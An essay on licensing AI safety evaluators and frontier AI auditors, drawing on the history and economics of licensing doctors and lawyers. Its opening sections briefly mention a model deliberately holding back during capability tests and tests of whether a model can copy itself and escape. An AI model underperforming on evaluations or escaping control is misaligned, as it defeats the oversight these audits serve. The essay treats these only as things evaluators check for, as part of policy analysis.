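# Licensing AI safety evaluators: what the history of professional licensing predicts

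## What a professional licence does, and why one is proposed for AI evaluators

A professional licence is a legal permission that a person or firm must have to do a certain kind of work. Doctors and lawyers need one, and so do barbers in many American states. According to Lehigh University, about 5 percent of American workers needed a licence in the early 1960s and about 30 percent did in 2018. In 2026, the idea of licensing spread to the new field of testing advanced AI models for danger. American state and federal lawmakers proposed that outside auditors help assess the risks of these models, and *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that August on the debate that followed. Any plan to use outside auditors has to settle who may act as one.

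### What evaluators and auditors do

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, uses performance instead. It counts a system as frontier as long as it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

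A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, evaluators build practice networks with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a human attacker would use, let it try many times and score how far it gets. Then they test the safeguards by trying to persuade the version that the public will use to comply with requests it refuses. Much of the skill lies in working out why a model failed. The model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. A careful evaluator tries to rule out the last two explanations before reporting "no dangerous capability found", but a careless one can report the same thing without doing so, and a reader would struggle to tell which report was which.

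A frontier AI audit examines the developer as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues define it as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The auditor examines the training process, governance records and use of computing power, and interviews staff. The audit is this broad because testing a single model misses much of the risk. A developer may run a powerful model internally and never sell it, a thief may copy the model, or managers facing a deadline may press the safety team to approve it early.

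Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Developers also change their systems so often that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Testing one model is mostly engineering, but an audit also requires something like the skills of an accountant and a security inspector. A single licensing examination seems unlikely to cover all of these skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers and specialty endorsements.

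### The ladder of credentials

Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) distinguishes three levels of control over an occupation. Registration is entry on an official list, open to anyone willing to sign. A registered taxi driver, for example, displays a number in the cab so that a passenger who comes to harm can identify the driver afterwards. Certification attests that a person has met a standard, but leaves others free to do the same work. Friedman's example was the certified public accountant, who had passed an examination to use the title. In most American states at the time, anyone could practise accountancy without it. Licensing prohibits people without a licence from doing the work, so a person who treats patients without one faces a fine or jail.

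In health care, a licence usually comes with what FindLaw calls scope-of-practice restrictions, which reserve certain tasks for members of the profession. A board can also suspend or revoke the licence, which is its main way of disciplining practitioners.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation, such as a drinking-water laboratory or a university, is competent. Where unaccredited rivals can still trade, it works much like certification. It becomes a licence once the law requires results to come from accredited laboratories, even if the statute doesn't call it one. Friedman saw the same change in accountancy, where states kept reserving more tasks for certified accountants, which made the certificate a licence for those tasks. Whether a bill on "accredited" or "registered" evaluators creates a licence therefore depends on what evaluators without the credential may still do.

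### Filtering developers directly or at one remove

A credential can filter AI developers in two ways. The blunter way is to require the developer itself to hold a licence. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee for this on 16 May 2023. According to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*, he proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences. The law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among those who backed a federal agency.

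In the Hygo News transcript of the hearing, Altman also asks for specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape, and for independent audits by experts who belong neither to the company nor to the agency. So even a direct licence would have required someone to choose outside evaluators.

The other way is to leave developers unlicensed but require them to be assessed by evaluators the government has approved. The FRONTIER Act is one of the American proposals on who may do this assessing. Brundage and colleagues would have a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee the evaluators, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors.

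Under the indirect design, the state needs enough expertise to recognise a good evaluator, but not enough to test a frontier model itself. The drawback is an extra step that can fail. If developers pick their own evaluators from the approved list, one lax firm can pass every developer that hires it. The scheme is then about as strict as its most lenient credential-holder, which is why it matters so much how the credential works.

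### Why a licence might help

The economic case for licensing begins with buyers who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show how this can stop trade. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner values a car at its quality while a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5. That is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them and average quality falls too. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no car sells.

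Careful evaluation faces the same problem as a good car in the used-car market. It costs more to produce than careless evaluation, and few will pay the difference if insurers, customers and the public can't tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers, where the responsible ones spend more on safety while the less cautious make similar claims for less money.

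Akerlof listed licensing, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that counteract the effects of quality uncertainty. The other two look weak for AI evaluators. A small testing firm can't credibly promise to compensate for a catastrophe. A brand name disciplines a seller only if buyers find out that the product was bad, and when disasters are rare, that might take years or happen too late to help. Akerlof also cautioned in the paper's introduction that such private institutions can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

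In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined the case of medicine. Patients can't try a treatment before having it, serious illness is too rare for them to learn from experience, and doctors know far more than patients about what a treatment will do. Arrow saw strict entry requirements as society's way of reducing this uncertainty, and found that more convincing than the view that doctors acted as a monopoly to raise their incomes. He granted that existing doctors gain from restricting entry, but thought the public pressure for it must have deeper causes. For him, the choice between licensing, certification and doing nothing depended on how hard it is for buyers to choose unaided and how bad the consequences of a mistake are. Buyers of AI evaluations find it hard to choose unaided, and the consequences of a mistake are serious.

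Arrow was not enthusiastic about licensing, though. He pointed out that licensing laws keep out cheaper substitutes, so doctors spend expensive hours on jobs such as immunisation that people with less training could do. In a footnote, he reports a remark by the economist Reuben Kessel that entry requirements "merely guarantee training", not good performance once the technology has changed. This may be the main difficulty with licensing AI evaluators, because their subject changes every few months.

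Later theory made the case for licensing more precise but narrower. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a compulsory investment in skill. In this model, training makes good work easier, so a trained person saves less by cutting corners. Licensing benefits buyers who care a lot about quality, at the expense of those who would have settled for something cheap. Leland (1979) showed that quality generally decays in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard helps in some of them. One condition that favours a standard, according to Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, is that good quality costs little to provide. The summary adds that certification would probably do better even where licensing helps. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger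 reworked the model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and concluded that a lemons market alone does not justify a licence.

Perhaps the best argument for licensing AI evaluators comes from Friedman, who opposed licences even for doctors but conceded that harm to third parties was a serious ground for them. An incompetent doctor who lets an epidemic loose harms strangers as well as the patients who chose to hire that doctor. A bad AI evaluation is similar, since the developer buys the evaluation and the public carries much of the risk. Friedman preferred certification, arguing that it is enough because a buyer who wants quality then knows where to find it. That argument is weaker for AI evaluations, because a developer in a hurry to release a model may not want quality.

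### Why many economists distrust licences

Friedman objected to licensing on political grounds. He argued that barbers care intensely about the rules for their trade, while their customers give those rules little thought and never testify before the legislature. Requests for licensing therefore come from members of the occupation and hardly ever from customers they have cheated, and the occupation ends up running the board. Friedman cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted only of practitioners.

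Licensing requirements then become less related to competence. A Texas statute of 1952 made pharmacists swear that they were not communists. In 1929, none of the eighteen states in a study of barbering required a diploma from a barber college; by the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required at least a thousand hours of schooling. Certification limits such requirements because customers can turn to uncertified practitioners when certified ones become too expensive. Licensing removes that limit by barring unlicensed people from practising.

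Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), turned the complaint into a general theory. He argued that, "as a rule", an industry acquires regulation and runs it for its own benefit. In his account, industries ask government to limit entry rather than give them money because a subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it. In American trucking, the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades, even though the freight they moved had grown enormously and hauliers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates.

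In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the 2023 hearing, Senator Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever having come to "plead with us to regulate them". Stigler's theory makes such requests less surprising, because a firm that can easily afford a licence gains when its smaller rivals can't. But the theory doesn't establish what motivated the witnesses. When Durbin asked Christina Montgomery of IBM directly, she answered that the company's business depended on public trust in the technology. A company could want a licence for both reasons.

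Stigler had less evidence for his theory than its fame suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler called the licensing results "not robust". The main pattern, that larger occupations obtained licences earlier, fits a more favourable explanation just as well. Legislatures may have acted first where the most people used a service and stood to gain from a standard. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who formalised Stigler's theory, later judged that capture fits trucking and occupational licences but does not easily explain the environmental regulation that grew up around 1970. A licence for AI evaluators would have features of both groups, because it would be an occupational licence inside a safety regime.

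Another objection to licensing is purely economic and applies even if the licensing board is not self-serving. Stanford GSB (2018) reported an argument by the finance scholar Jonathan Berk that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, so driving them out mainly reduces competition and makes the service more expensive. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that licensing reduces the surplus by an average of 12 percent in occupations that only some states license. Berk's argument carries less weight for AI evaluators, because a low price compensates the developer who buys a doubtful audit but not third parties.

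### One hundred evaluators

The effect of a licence depends heavily on how scarce evaluators are, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 evaluators, half careful and half careless, who can each do one audit a year. A careful audit is worth 100 and a careless one 20, so the average is 60. If 90 percent of the careful evaluators and 30 percent of the careless ones pass a licensing exam, 45 careful and 15 careless evaluators remain. The average value of an audit rises to (45 × 100 + 15 × 20) / 60 = 80, but the number of audits they can do each year falls from 100 to 60.

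If the country needs 100 audits, making the exam a licensing requirement lowers their total value from 6,000 to 4,800, because 40 audits don't happen. If it needs only 60 and would otherwise have chosen evaluators at random, the total rises from 3,600 to 4,800. The break-even point is 80 audits.

The same exam could instead serve as a certificate, with the 40 who failed still free to work. Of those 40 evaluators, 5 are careful and 35 are careless, and their average audit is worth 30. The result then depends on what developers want.

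| Use of the exam | 100 audits needed | 60 audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| No exam | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Licence | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Certificate, developers prefer evaluators who passed | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Certificate, developers prefer evaluators who failed | 6,000 | 2,800 |

When developers want careful evaluations, the certificate is never worse than the licence and sometimes much better, as Friedman would expect. But it can be worse than having no exam at all if developers want lenient evaluations, because they can use it to work out which evaluators to hire.

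The example assumes that a careless audit is worth something, but a clean report on a dangerous model could well be worse than no report. If each careless audit instead does damage of 50, the 100 audits without an exam are worth 2,500 in total and the 60 audits under a licence are worth 3,750, so the licence is better even though 40 audits go undone. The licence is better whenever a careless audit is worth less than about −14. The example also holds the pool of auditors fixed, whereas over some years higher fees would draw people in and some of those who failed would train and try again. How quickly the pool grows depends partly on whether the people who run the exam want it to grow.

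The argument above also assumes that careful people tend to pass the exam. To check this for a real profession, we need to know what the entry tests measure and whether that is related to good work later on. We also need to know whether the tests keep out the incompetent or the poor, the foreign-trained and the unconventional, and whether their exclusion benefits clients, the remaining practitioners or both. Another question is who deals with licence-holders who do bad work. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* reports that boards usually pursue unlicensed outsiders with more zeal than they discipline their own members. Most of these answers depend on who controls the body that grants the credential. Practitioners know the work but profit from scarcity, while officials have less to gain but may know much less. For AI evaluators, control could also fall to the developers under assessment, who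 employ many of the people able to judge.

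## Medicine: higher standards, closed schools and weak discipline

American doctors have needed licences for well over a century, long enough to see who gains and who loses from an entry test. For much of the nineteenth century, most states let anyone treat patients. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild*, full licensing began in the second half of that century, especially in medicine and related fields.

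Under West Virginia's law from the early 1880s, doctors could qualify by holding a diploma from a medical college that the state board of health considered reputable, showing ten years of practice in the state, or passing the board's examination. The ten-year rule is an example of grandfathering, which gives existing practitioners the credential without the new test. Frank Dent had practised for only about six years, and the board rejected his diploma from a Cincinnati college. He kept treating patients, and a court fined him. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that few patients can judge a doctor's learning, so a state may demand proof of it, provided the requirements relate to the work and people can meet them by reasonable study. Boards could now decide which colleges were reputable, and colleges whose graduates couldn't get licences were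 unlikely to survive.

### The Flexner Report

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors, set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904. The council inspected and graded medical schools, and state boards increasingly refused to license graduates of the lowest-graded schools. A private association's grades thus came to determine whether a school's graduates could practice.

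The Carnegie Foundation then hired Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training, to survey the schools independently. He visited 155 of them in 18 months and used Johns Hopkins as the standard, as *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers* recounts. Johns Hopkins had laboratories, a teaching hospital and a large endowment, while many of the others depended on student fees. His 1910 report recommended keeping 31 schools.

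The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1904, about 130 in 1910 and 85 in 1920. A good part of the decline therefore came before the report, as the council's grades and the rising cost of laboratory teaching forced weak schools to close.

### The Black medical schools

Seven of the medical schools open in 1910 trained Black doctors, while most others turned Black students away. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* (Gasman, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that Flexner judged five of the seven to be "in no position to make any contribution of value". He recommended keeping only Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville. The other five closed between 1910 and 1923. Other schools did not take in the students these five would have taught, and in 1968 Black students still made up only 2 percent of American medical enrolment.

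*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many doctors the five schools would have trained by 2019. It assumes that each school started at its historical average, which ranged from 2.6 graduates a year at Knoxville to 11 at Leonard in North Carolina, and then grew by a fixed number of graduates a year, up to a ceiling of 100. At 0.9 extra graduates a year, a rate taken from Howard and Meharry, the five schools would have produced 27,773 doctors. At 1.3, the rate at the much newer Morehouse School of Medicine, they would have produced 35,315. If just the two schools still operating in 1912 had survived, the totals would be 10,587 and 13,403.

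The larger figures are probably too high. Howard and Meharry's combined output grew from about 100 graduates a year in 1930 to 181 in 2019, an average increase of 0.9 a year, but the study applies that combined rate to each closed school separately. If each school had grown at half that rate, as the average survivor did, the total would be about 15,400 doctors rather than 27,773. The totals also include graduates of all races and assume that very small schools, such as Knoxville, which had produced 26 doctors in ten years, would have lasted a century. Even 15,400 is a large loss, given that Black doctors still made up less than 8 percent of American physicians in 2019.

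Historians disagree about how far Flexner caused the closures. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine* names him as the most influential factor. Campbell and colleagues call the report a turning point but list other causes. The medical schools were short of money, and their students were poor and had been educated in segregated schools. Seven other Black medical schools had closed or merged before 1910. Enrolment at the remaining ones had begun to fall by 1906, after the Association of American Medical Colleges required entrants to have a four-year high-school diploma.

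That requirement probably deserves more attention than Flexner's opinions. It applied to everyone and looked like a modest academic standard, but many Black students in the South had no four-year high school to attend. Such a rule would have left the schools short of students even without the report.

### How a doctor qualifies today

Licensing still starts with a degree from an accredited medical school. A committee sponsored by the AMA and the Association of American Medical Colleges accredits the schools that grant MDs. Students must also pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination. Most take two parts in medical school and the third during residency, the supervised hospital training that follows. Another private body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), must accredit the residency programme. Training for a specialty takes three to seven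 years, though many states grant graduates of American schools a full licence after the first year or two. The state board checks the applicant's record before issuing the licence.

The number of residency places limits how many people can become doctors. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for much of the training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of places it supports at existing teaching hospitals. A candidate can pass every examination and still not become a doctor because no hospital has a place.

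Doctors who trained abroad have to prove that their degree is genuine, pass the first two parts of the examination and show that they know English. Traditionally, most then had to do a residency in North America, even if they had already practised elsewhere for twenty years.

### Relicensing Soviet doctors in Israel

It is hard to tell whether making experienced doctors requalify protects patients, because doctors who succeed differ from those who don't. Kugler and Sauer (2005), in *Doctors without Borders?*, found a partial way around this problem in Israel, where about 12,500 Soviet physicians arrived between October 1989 and August 1993, nearly doubling the country's potential supply of doctors.

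The health ministry required most immigrant doctors with less than 20 years' experience to take a licensing examination. Those with more experience worked under observation for six months and then received a permanent licence almost automatically. A doctor with 19 years' experience is presumably much like one with 21, but the two faced very different requirements. In a sample of 731 of these immigrants, interviewed in 1994, 73 percent of those on the examination track had obtained a licence, against 89 percent of those on the observation track.

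In a simple comparison, licensed immigrants earned 90 to 114 percent more than unlicensed ones. Kugler and Sauer then used the 20-year rule to isolate doctors who got a licence only because they were exempt from the examination. For this group, the licence raised earnings by 180 to 340 percent. The higher second estimate suggests that immigrants who obtained licences would have earned less without one than those who did not obtain them, which Kugler and Sauer call negative selection.

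Their model shows how an entry test can put off the more able candidates. A doctor gives up one period's wages to requalify and then works for one period. Requalifying is worthwhile if

(*w*<sub>L</sub> − *w*<sub>U</sub>) / (1 + *r*) ≥ *C*/*h* + *w*<sub>U</sub>

where *w*<sub>L</sub> is the doctor's wage with a licence, *w*<sub>U</sub> the wage without one, *r* the discount rate, *C* the cost of study and fees, and *h* the doctor's skill. Greater skill makes the study easier, but it also raises the wages the doctor gives up in order to study. Take *r* as zero, and suppose a weaker doctor could earn 2 without a licence and 5 with one. The licence adds 3 and costs 2 in lost wages, so it pays as long as study costs less than 1. A stronger doctor who could earn 3 without a licence and 6 with one also gains 3 but loses 3, and so has no reason to requalify even if study is free.

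Kugler and Sauer concluded that making relicensing cheaper might raise the average quality of doctors. I would treat that as a possibility rather than a finding, because they had no data on patients and inferred doctors' skill from their earning power outside medicine. Their estimates are also imprecise. One of the main ones put the gain at 1,638 shekels a month with a standard error of 706, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 250 and 3,000.

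### New routes for foreign-trained doctors

American states have begun to try something like Israel's observation track. Under the new laws, an experienced foreign doctor gets a provisional licence, works under supervision for an employer and can later move to a full licence without repeating residency. According to WES's *27 States Expand Pathways for Internationally Trained Physicians in 2026* (2026), 27 states had passed an alternative route by May 2026, and 13 were accepting applications. WES is a non-profit that helped draft some of the laws. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) uses a narrower definition, and its *States with Enacted and Proposed Additional Licensure Pathways* lists 18 states where a foreign-trained doctor can obtain a full licence without an accredited North American residency.

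Few doctors have gained licences under these laws so far. Washington, which has about 30,000 physicians, passed the first in 2021 and had licensed 50 people by the time WES wrote. Illinois had issued four provisional licences.

Much now depends on the medical boards, which write the detailed rules. In August 2025 a commission on the new routes issued guidance on assessing and supervising provisional licensees (ACGME, *Advisory Commission Releases Recommendations and Toolkit to Inform Assessment and Supervision*, 2025). The FSMB and the ACGME both helped to develop such guidance, so the organisations behind the old route are also shaping its alternative. They know how to assess doctors, but they may be inclined to rebuild the old requirements. *Implementing new licensing pathways that work for international doctors and American patients* (Wolfson, Mansell and Hall, 2025) urged boards to remove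 unnecessary barriers and make sure applicants can find sponsors and jobs.

### Did licensing help patients?

The best evidence that licensing improved health comes from midwives. American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences in timing, and differences in the details of the laws, to estimate how licensing affected death rates. They found that it cut maternal mortality by 7 to 8 percent and may have reduced infant mortality slightly.

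In the first three decades of the century, roughly 600 to 900 American women died in childbirth for every 100,000 live births. A reduction of 7 to 8 percent would mean about 40 to 70 fewer deaths per 100,000, a substantial benefit from a fairly simple law. Many midwives then had little formal training, so requiring some for a licence could improve their work a lot. The Soviet doctors in Israel had already trained and practised for years, so another examination probably improved their work less.

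Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, asked why licensing spread in the same era. They studied the laws in eleven occupations and their effect on entry, and for medicine they also looked at earnings, mortality and malpractice. They concluded that the evidence fits Stigler's theory of capture by the industry less well than it fits a real information problem, in which customers found practitioners harder to judge as knowledge advanced and practitioners specialised. These findings count against the view that licensing was a racket from the start, but they don't show how boards behaved later, once they had practitioners' incomes to protect.

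### From complaint to sanction

A disciplinary case usually begins with a complaint from a patient, a hospital or another doctor. Staff check whether the complaint falls within the board's powers. If it does, an investigator gathers records, interviews witnesses and often asks a specialist to review the care. The board can then close the case, negotiate a settlement or file formal charges. If the doctor contests the charges, a hearing follows and the board decides the outcome. It can issue a reprimand, impose probation, restrict what the doctor may do, or suspend or revoke the licence. The doctor can appeal to a court.

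Doctors usually keep working while a disciplinary case is pending. Boards can suspend a licence before a hearing, but the legal test is demanding. In Ohio, the board needs clear and convincing evidence of a violation and must also find that continued practice presents a danger of immediate and serious harm (De Pew, 2025, *Formal Action Report*).

The ordinary disciplinary process can take years, as a case from Washington state shows. Hiruko (2026), in *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct*, reported that four patients complained to the state medical commission about the same gynaecologist between January 2022 and 2024. The commission filed charges in April 2025 and restricted his licence that September, more than three and a half years after the first complaint. At least 84 patients have since sued over his care. He told investigators he had not behaved inappropriately, and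 the claims in the lawsuits remain allegations.

State law required the commission to tell the news media when it filed charges. In a second article, *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused*, Hiruko reported that the commission waited six weeks in this case, and that one patient alleges the physician abused her during that time. For 12 other physicians, the commission announced the charges only after it had closed the case.

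### How often boards act

The consumer group Public Citizen ranks the boards by how often they take serious action, meaning action with a clear effect on a doctor's ability to practise. Suspensions and restrictions count, but probation doesn't. The figures below come from Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. Where a state has a separate board for osteopathic physicians, the table shows the main board.

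| State board | Physicians licensed, 2022 | Serious actions per year | Per 1,000 physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 |
| Washington | 29,855 | 35 | 1.18 |
| Arizona | 28,384 | 30 | 1.06 |
| California | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 |
| Georgia | 41,659 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 |

The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Teegardin (2026) reports in *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* that Alaska, Ohio and Alabama came top in the newest ranking, for 2023–2025, while Georgia came second to last and Indiana last.

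Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the differences to the boards, on the assumption that doctors are about equally good everywhere. That seems reasonable for Ohio, whose rate is almost eleven times its neighbour's, but less so for small states. Alaska ranked fifteenth in 2021 to 2023 with five serious actions a year, so a few more cases could have taken it to the top. Boards with high rates can still be slow. Washington ranked ninth in the period when complaints against the gynaecologist were accumulating. Arizona ranked eleventh, and Fischer (2026), in *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients*, reported that its board was taking so long over complaints that it put patients at risk.

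Stronger evidence of weak discipline comes from doctors whom others had already flagged. Oshel and Steinbrook found that 9,837 physicians had at least five malpractice payments on record by the end of 2023, and that boards had never acted against 75 percent of them. Some of these doctors may work in specialties where patients sue often, but that explanation is weaker for the 933 physicians whom hospitals or similar organisations had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. Only 54 percent of them had ever faced board action of any kind.

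Boards can look up such records in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Hospitals must check it at least every two years, but federal law doesn't require boards to check it. A board can receive automatic alerts about its licensees for $2.50 per physician a year, but in 2023, 32 boards had enrolled no physicians. Alerts alone don't solve the problem, since Massachusetts enrolled nearly all its physicians and still ranked 38th of 54 boards. Patients can't look up a doctor in the database, and the AMA has opposed giving them access.

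Many boards are also short of staff. Georgia's has a backlog and plans to ask for 25 new positions. The state spends much of the board's licence-fee income on other things. A state audit recommended six years ago that the board keep the money, but lawmakers largely ignored its advice (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026, *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*). Physicians hold 13 of the board's 15 seats. Oshel and Steinbrook want governors to appoint more members of the public, who have less reason than physicians to protect a doctor's livelihood.

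Letting boards keep their fees could also lead them to restrict entry. A study by Peterson, Pandya and Leblang, reported by Good Authority, found that between 1973 and 2010 states with self-financing boards set stricter requirements for foreign-trained doctors. States that demanded longer supervised training also attracted fewer of these doctors. The researchers' explanation for the stricter requirements is that practising physicians can more easily capture a self-financing board. If they are right, the money that would let Georgia investigate more complaints could also make its board less willing to admit newcomers, unless the state changes who sits on it.

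## Law: the bar examination and the ban on unlicensed practice

American lawyers, like doctors, need a licence from the state where they practise. The state's highest court usually grants it, with help from a board of bar examiners and often from the state bar, an official body that lawyers in many states must join. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national association, but it gained much influence over who becomes a lawyer because most states came to require a degree from an ABA-accredited law school.

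### How a lawyer qualifies

An applicant normally completes four years of college and three years of law school, passes the bar examination and goes through a character review that covers matters such as criminal convictions, debts and academic cheating. Most states also require a separate legal ethics test. *Modern Diploma Privilege* (Christopher, 2023) describes the bar examination as generally a two-day, closed-book test for which candidates cram full-time for eight to ten weeks. They memorise thousands of legal rules and apply them in essays and multiple-choice questions.

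A separate rule bans the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary by state, but people without a licence generally may not represent others in court, draft legal documents for them or advise them on how the law applies to their situation. A shop can sell a blank divorce form, but an employee who tells a customer what to write on it to keep the house may be breaking the law. The ban covers simple work as well as difficult work, so people who can't afford a lawyer often have no cheaper professional to turn to.

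### Why the examination replaced the diploma

In the nineteenth century, the bar examination was often a few minutes of questions from a local judge. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, mentions a former butcher in Illinois whose questions covered brandy, the jurist Blackstone and who wrote Shakespeare's works. To attract students, law schools persuaded legislatures to let their graduates practise without any examination, which was known as the diploma privilege. Thirty-two states had it at some point.

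In 1921, the American Bar Association condemned diploma privilege, which let law school graduates join the bar without taking the bar examination. Evening law schools were then bringing immigrants and working-class students into the profession, and leaders of the bar complained of overcrowding. Some southern states later abolished the privilege to keep out Black lawyers. South Carolina opened a separate law school for Black students in 1947 and ended the privilege just before the first class graduated in 1950. By the end of the 1980s, only Wisconsin still had it.

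### Does the examination protect clients?

Graduates of Wisconsin's two law schools can practise there without taking the bar examination, while most other newcomers must pass one. Markovic reviewed the state's public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019 and checked how each lawyer had qualified. The rates below are calculated from his counts.

| Route into the Wisconsin bar | Lawyers in the state | Disciplinary cases | Cases per 100 lawyers | Per 100, without lawyers now out of state |
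|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma privilege | 8,028 | 413 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Examination | 4,729 | 253 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The two groups have almost the same record, but by a rough calculation, the figures in the last column are compatible with anything from 12 percent fewer cases per head among diploma lawyers to 25 percent more. The diploma lawyers all attended one of two schools that the state's lawyers respect, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a state dropped the examination for graduates of weak schools.

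Kyle Rozema studied four small states that in the 1980s abolished the diploma privilege, which had let law graduates qualify without a bar examination. He compared graduates of the affected law schools before and after the change, using lawyers in nearby states to account for wider trends. According to the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), the two groups had similar disciplinary records for the first ten years. Within 25 years, 5.1 percent of those who qualified without an examination had received a public sanction, and requiring the examination cut this to 3.9 percent, or 12 fewer lawyers in every thousand.

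Even this small effect may not come from the bar examination. The same states changed other entry rules at about the same time, such as adding an ethics test, and Rozema could only measure the combined effect. Markovic adds that an examination taken at the start of a career should have its effect early, not after two decades. His argument is weakened by the fact that discipline of any kind tends to come late. In his own Wisconsin data, the average disciplined lawyer had practised for more than 23 years.

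Other studies found that lawyers who struggled with the examination were disciplined more often later. In Tennessee, those who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on the first. A Connecticut study found a similar pattern, but examination results had no separate effect once it accounted for grades and law school rank. Graduates with weaker records more often work alone or in small firms, where nobody else returns clients' calls when the lawyer is busy.

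Disciplinary records are also a poor measure of what the examination tests. Only 4 percent of the Connecticut violations concerned competence, and most of the rest involved problems such as neglect, fees and clients' money. A lawyer who knows too little contract law can practice for thirty years without a client noticing. The evidence suggests that the examination does little to prevent misconduct, but whether it improves legal work is mostly untested.

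### Pass marks, earnings and race

Each state sets its own pass mark, and a higher one means fewer lawyers. ABA Journal's *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?* reported Rozema's estimate, from later work, that abolishing the examination would increase the supply of lawyers by 16 percent. Markovic's figures for 2015 to 2017 do not show fewer complaints in states with high pass marks, as would be expected if high pass marks protected clients. Complaint rates were above average in Colorado and Oregon, which had high pass marks, and below average in Minnesota and North Dakota, which had low ones.

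Pagliero (2011), in *What is the objective of professional licensing?*, used the market for newly qualified American lawyers to test Stigler's capture theory, which holds that regulation serves the regulated profession. Boards acting for the public should stop raising the examination standard once the gain in quality no longer justifies the higher price, whereas captured boards would raise it further. He concluded that the evidence supports capture. The result depends on an economic model of how quality and pay respond to the standard, so it is evidence of who benefited from the pass marks rather than of what examiners intended.

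*Estimating the Returns to Occupational Licensing* (Bamieh, Cintolesi and Pagliero, 2026) gives a more direct estimate of what a licence is worth. It looks at Italian law graduates who scored close to the pass mark, where a point or two separates people of nearly equal ability. Those who became lawyers after barely passing earned about 20,000 euros a year more, a gain of 50 percent. Some of that gain may come from more valuable work that only lawyers can do, but very little of it can come from greater ability.

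The pass mark also affects racial groups differently. Linda Wightman's 1998 study for the Law School Admission Council followed more than 23,000 graduates of accredited schools. About 92 percent of white candidates and 61 percent of Black candidates passed the first time, and 97 percent and 78 percent eventually passed. Part of the remaining gap comes from candidates who did not try again. Markovic reports that in the same study, nearly 11 percent of Black candidates failed once and never returned, compared with about 2 percent of white candidates. Retaking the exam means more months of study, often without pay, so it favors candidates with money and free time as well as knowledge.

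A single year's failures also overstate how many people the bar examination excludes, because people can retake it. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* quotes a paper by Frisby, Erman and Quintanilla that describes nearly 30,000 people who failed in 2019 as "lost to the profession". Many of them probably passed later, since almost 90 percent of the 2017 graduates of accredited schools passed within two years.

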